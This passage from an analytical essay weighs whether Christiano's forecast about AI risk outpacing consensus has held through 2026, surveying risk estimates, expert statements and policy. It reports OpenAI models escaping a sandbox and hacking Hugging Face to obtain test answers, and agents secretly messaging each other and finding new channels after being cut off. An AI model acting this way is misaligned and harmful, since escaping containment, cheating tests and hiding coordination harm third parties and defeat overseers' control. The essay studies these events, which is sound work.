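When somebody shared the post on another forum in 2022, a commenter listed what Yudkowsky and Christiano seemed to agree on, including that dangerous systems "could exist soon, and there won't necessarily be a 'fire alarm.'" The commenter kept "could" and "necessarily" but left out the forecast about consensus, which is the part of agreement 2 that can be tested against events. The commenter also wrote that such systems "are being developed", which is more definite than anything in Christiano's sentence.

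Other readers have mostly focused on the disagreements. A long review of the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022 discusses the speed of AI progress, Christiano's approach to alignment and his charge of overconfidence, but not agreement 2. A later critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book used the post's comparison between training AI and breeding animals. These few cases suggest that people have read the sentence as common ground and seldom examined it.

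## Whether the sentence has held up by the end of 2026

In 2022 Christiano gave no yearly figure for the risk, but he has since given several. It is harder to say how close people are to a consensus.

### Christiano's estimates

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and also joined its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a footnote he estimated this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He also used the word "meaningful" in agreement 2, so he would probably count 4% a year as meaningful there too.

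If the risk p is the same in each of the three years, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.15, so p ≈ 5.3%.

Since he gave the first year only 4%, the other two must average about 5.9%. In September, then, he expected the risk to rise.

His main reason is that AI may soon do AI research without people, which he thought could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Each improvement would then supply more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, though he calls the evidence for such a feedback loop "very uncertain". He also worries that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to seek power and cover their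 tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical.

By November he sounded more alarmed. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported him saying at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that people had seen roughly what they might expect to see "shortly before something really bad would happen". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes two estimates from the lectures. Christiano compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can. He also estimated a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, misalignment would prevent people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage.

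A few days later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

These figures describe different things. The 20% includes collateral damage, and the coin flip applies only if nobody takes the slower and safer route. The rise since September may also be smaller than it sounds, because 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he did point to new evidence, hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

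Judging by his figures, much of a sceptic's disagreement with him could be about timing. He thinks the risk is "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving, he must think it would take control more than 30% of the time. Someone could accept that and still give superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving within a year, which would make the yearly risk roughly 0.3%.

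Other forecasters have given far lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Extinction is narrower than takeover, and these forecasts are four years old. The participants thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. This error is a reason to distrust their sense of timing, though not necessarily their view of what superintelligence would do.

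Wilkins objects that Christiano's actions undermine his position, since somebody who believed it would be unlikely to sit on OpenAI's board. This is an argument about his sincerity, not his estimate. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He gave the interview as a private citizen.

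Christiano has moved some way towards Yudkowsky on how fast AI could advance, which affects the words "per year". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on another of the lectures, in which he described AI going from relatively moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. People would then have very little time to live alongside dangerous AI and change their minds about it.

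### Who agrees, and about what

Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% over the long run, so the typical researcher saw less risk in the whole future than Christiano now sees in the next year. The survey shows that researchers took the possibility seriously, but not that they thought it was near, and many may have changed their minds since.

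The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. This is direct evidence that there was no strong consensus, at least before the events of last summer.

People who sign the same statement may agree less than it suggests. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability or date, so someone who expected a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 could sign it. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. People could support that because they feared for their jobs or their freedom. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN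 #78* covered nationwide protests against data centers and two open letters from the summer of 2026, one in favor of controls on the pace of AI development and the other in defense of models that anyone can download. The first letter shows support for caution, but neither the second letter nor the protests show agreement about extinction.

The clearest recent agreement on existential risk came in September, when leading AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of possible human extinction (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). This shows agreement among a few famous scientists, not across the whole field.

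Officials are worried too, but mostly about hacking. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, write that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials in April because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In June President Trump ordered a classified process for evaluating the most advanced models' hacking abilities, and the government briefly used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A government can take these steps to protect banks and military networks without believing that AI might take control from humanity.

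China has gone further in words. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though this does not show what Chinese researchers believe or what the government will do. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI that month and agreed on caution. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account called for keeping AI under human control.

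Christiano also admitted to Patel that few people share his view that developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms. He argues that developers' security is too weak to prevent theft, so if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the work and race ahead. His admission is weak evidence about whether people agree on the risk, because someone could agree with him about the 10% and reject this remedy, or support it purely for national security.

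### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It had loosened the usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The models escaped an environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and a small set of internal datasets.

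Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

In August, the Center for AI Safety reported that AI agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May and helping each other complete their tasks. On 4 July, their changes to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI removed the access they had gained, repaired the system and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and continued anyway. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

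Many people called the incident a warning shot. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that it was a clear one, and OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot" in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, called the incident a wake-up call about loss of control. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this and that nobody knew how to prevent it.

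Others thought the models had done roughly what people set them up to do. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, called the story of rogue machines a distraction. Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the real lesson was how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

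Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes furthest. He says the agents coordinated because OpenAI had instructed them to, and that either OpenAI had permitted the access or its barriers were badly built. He adds that METR, which investigated the incident, did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. These points are a good reason to be careful about how far the models overcame real barriers, but a weaker reason to dismiss the incident, because OpenAI plainly did not want its models to hack another company, whoever was at fault. As Platformer argues, AI companies can be responsible for their models without having them fully under control.

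### What people did about it

OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened security and slowed some research. Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader* reported that the company paused training on some of its most advanced models. OpenAI also delayed a model called Astra, though people were using it by October. Anthropic and Meta looked for similar behaviour, and each found that its own models had hacked into companies.

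In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders asked three companies to pause development. The White House finished a framework under which companies can submit models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The review is officially voluntary and covers hacking abilities. Officials decided not to publish the details. The framework grew out of the June order, so the Hugging Face incident cannot have prompted it.

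This was much more than the shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares had described, but it was not a fire alarm. In the week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That would have been very awkward to do if everybody had known that everybody else saw an urgent danger.

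Grace had suggested building alarms in advance, by choosing measurable thresholds and agreeing on what should follow if they were crossed. California and New York did something like this when they required large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents. But the laws apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the incident, but companies including OpenAI had lobbied to weaken it.

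### A conclusion or an observation?

Long before this incident, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern had argued that there would be no warning shots, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The remark probably dates from 2024 and concerns Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users the year before. A February 2023 post was titled *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, but other people found Sydney funny. Gwern thought that incidents short of disaster would always look amateurish, so some people would see a warning shot where others saw a minor bug. Companies would fix each one, nothing terrible would follow, and people would get used to them.

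The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. People who accepted the same basic facts drew different conclusions. Hobbhahn saw a lesson about loss of control, while Axios saw a warning to people who defend computer networks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions, because the closed ones had refused to help analyse the attack. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* that he was grateful the failure was so easy to prevent, but that this also let people blame it on incompetence. OpenAI staff had seen models break out of their test environments before and had tried to patch each case. An anonymous employee told Booth that what looked like a big warning shot from outside had been happening internally for a while.

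But incidents are more informative than Gwern's remark suggests. An incident can strengthen the support for a conclusion, and this one showed that AI agents can hack a real company without instructions to do so. It also led other companies to check their own systems, where they found more cases. Several ambiguous events together can move people who could easily have explained away each one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, doubted that the incident alone would prompt regulation, but thought that it and Mythos together made the trend clear to regulators.

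A more serious event might not be any clearer. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and confuse people about what was happening. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or the companies.

One campaigner imagines something similar without deliberate deception. An AI that runs intensive care machines causes thousands of deaths, but the news comes out one hospital at a time, with the deaths blamed on a power cut at one and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI told the public that its own models were responsible.

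### Concern without a disaster

An AI researcher with more than fifteen years' experience of these debates argued in August 2026 that nobody needs to wait for a disaster. The researcher had seen concern about AI grow steadily, and very quickly since the start of 2026, and thought job losses could turn people against AI even if no system ever escapes control. The researcher also argued that most people care but are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, and that campaigners can change this.

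The researcher's more original argument is that AI is unlike the usual cases in which regulation followed a disaster. Politicians could wait for those disasters because their own lives were not clearly at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them or take away their power, so once they understood this, they would treat it like a possible war. Governments saw the potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

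That example also shows a weakness in the argument, because recognising a danger to oneself can lead to a race. Governments that understood the danger of nuclear weapons built thousands of them, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the terms for giving them up. A commenter raised a different objection, that people mostly change beliefs like these after something visceral happens, but thought a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

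If the researcher is right, a consensus could form within a few years without any fire alarm. Agreement 2 could still hold in that case, because on Christiano's figures the yearly risk was already meaningful in September 2026, so a consensus in 2027 would be late.

### What would count against the sentence

On the strict reading of agreement 2, a consensus could be closer than the arguments over Hugging Face suggest, because someone who blames OpenAI's carelessness can still think dangerous systems are plausible within five years. If nine in ten researchers said so in a survey, that would be good evidence of a consensus. The consensus would refute Christiano only if AI at that time could not have caused an existential catastrophe.

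Without a consensus, the forecast cannot yet have failed. If Christiano is right about the risk, the danger came before any consensus, as he forecast. If the risk is really a tiny fraction of a percent, the forecast is not yet settled, because a consensus might still form before the danger arrives.

Anyone who uses Christiano's 4% or 10% to show that agreement 2 has come true is assuming half of what is in question. A sceptic will reject those figures, and there is no consensus in large part because so many informed people do.

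A fairer test would use a measure that both sides had accepted beforehand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a partial example, because it defined a "critical" level of hacking ability before any of the company's models had reached it. In August OpenAI said Astra might be the first to reach it. But OpenAI chose that threshold itself, and a model could pass it and still be far from able to take control of humanity's future.
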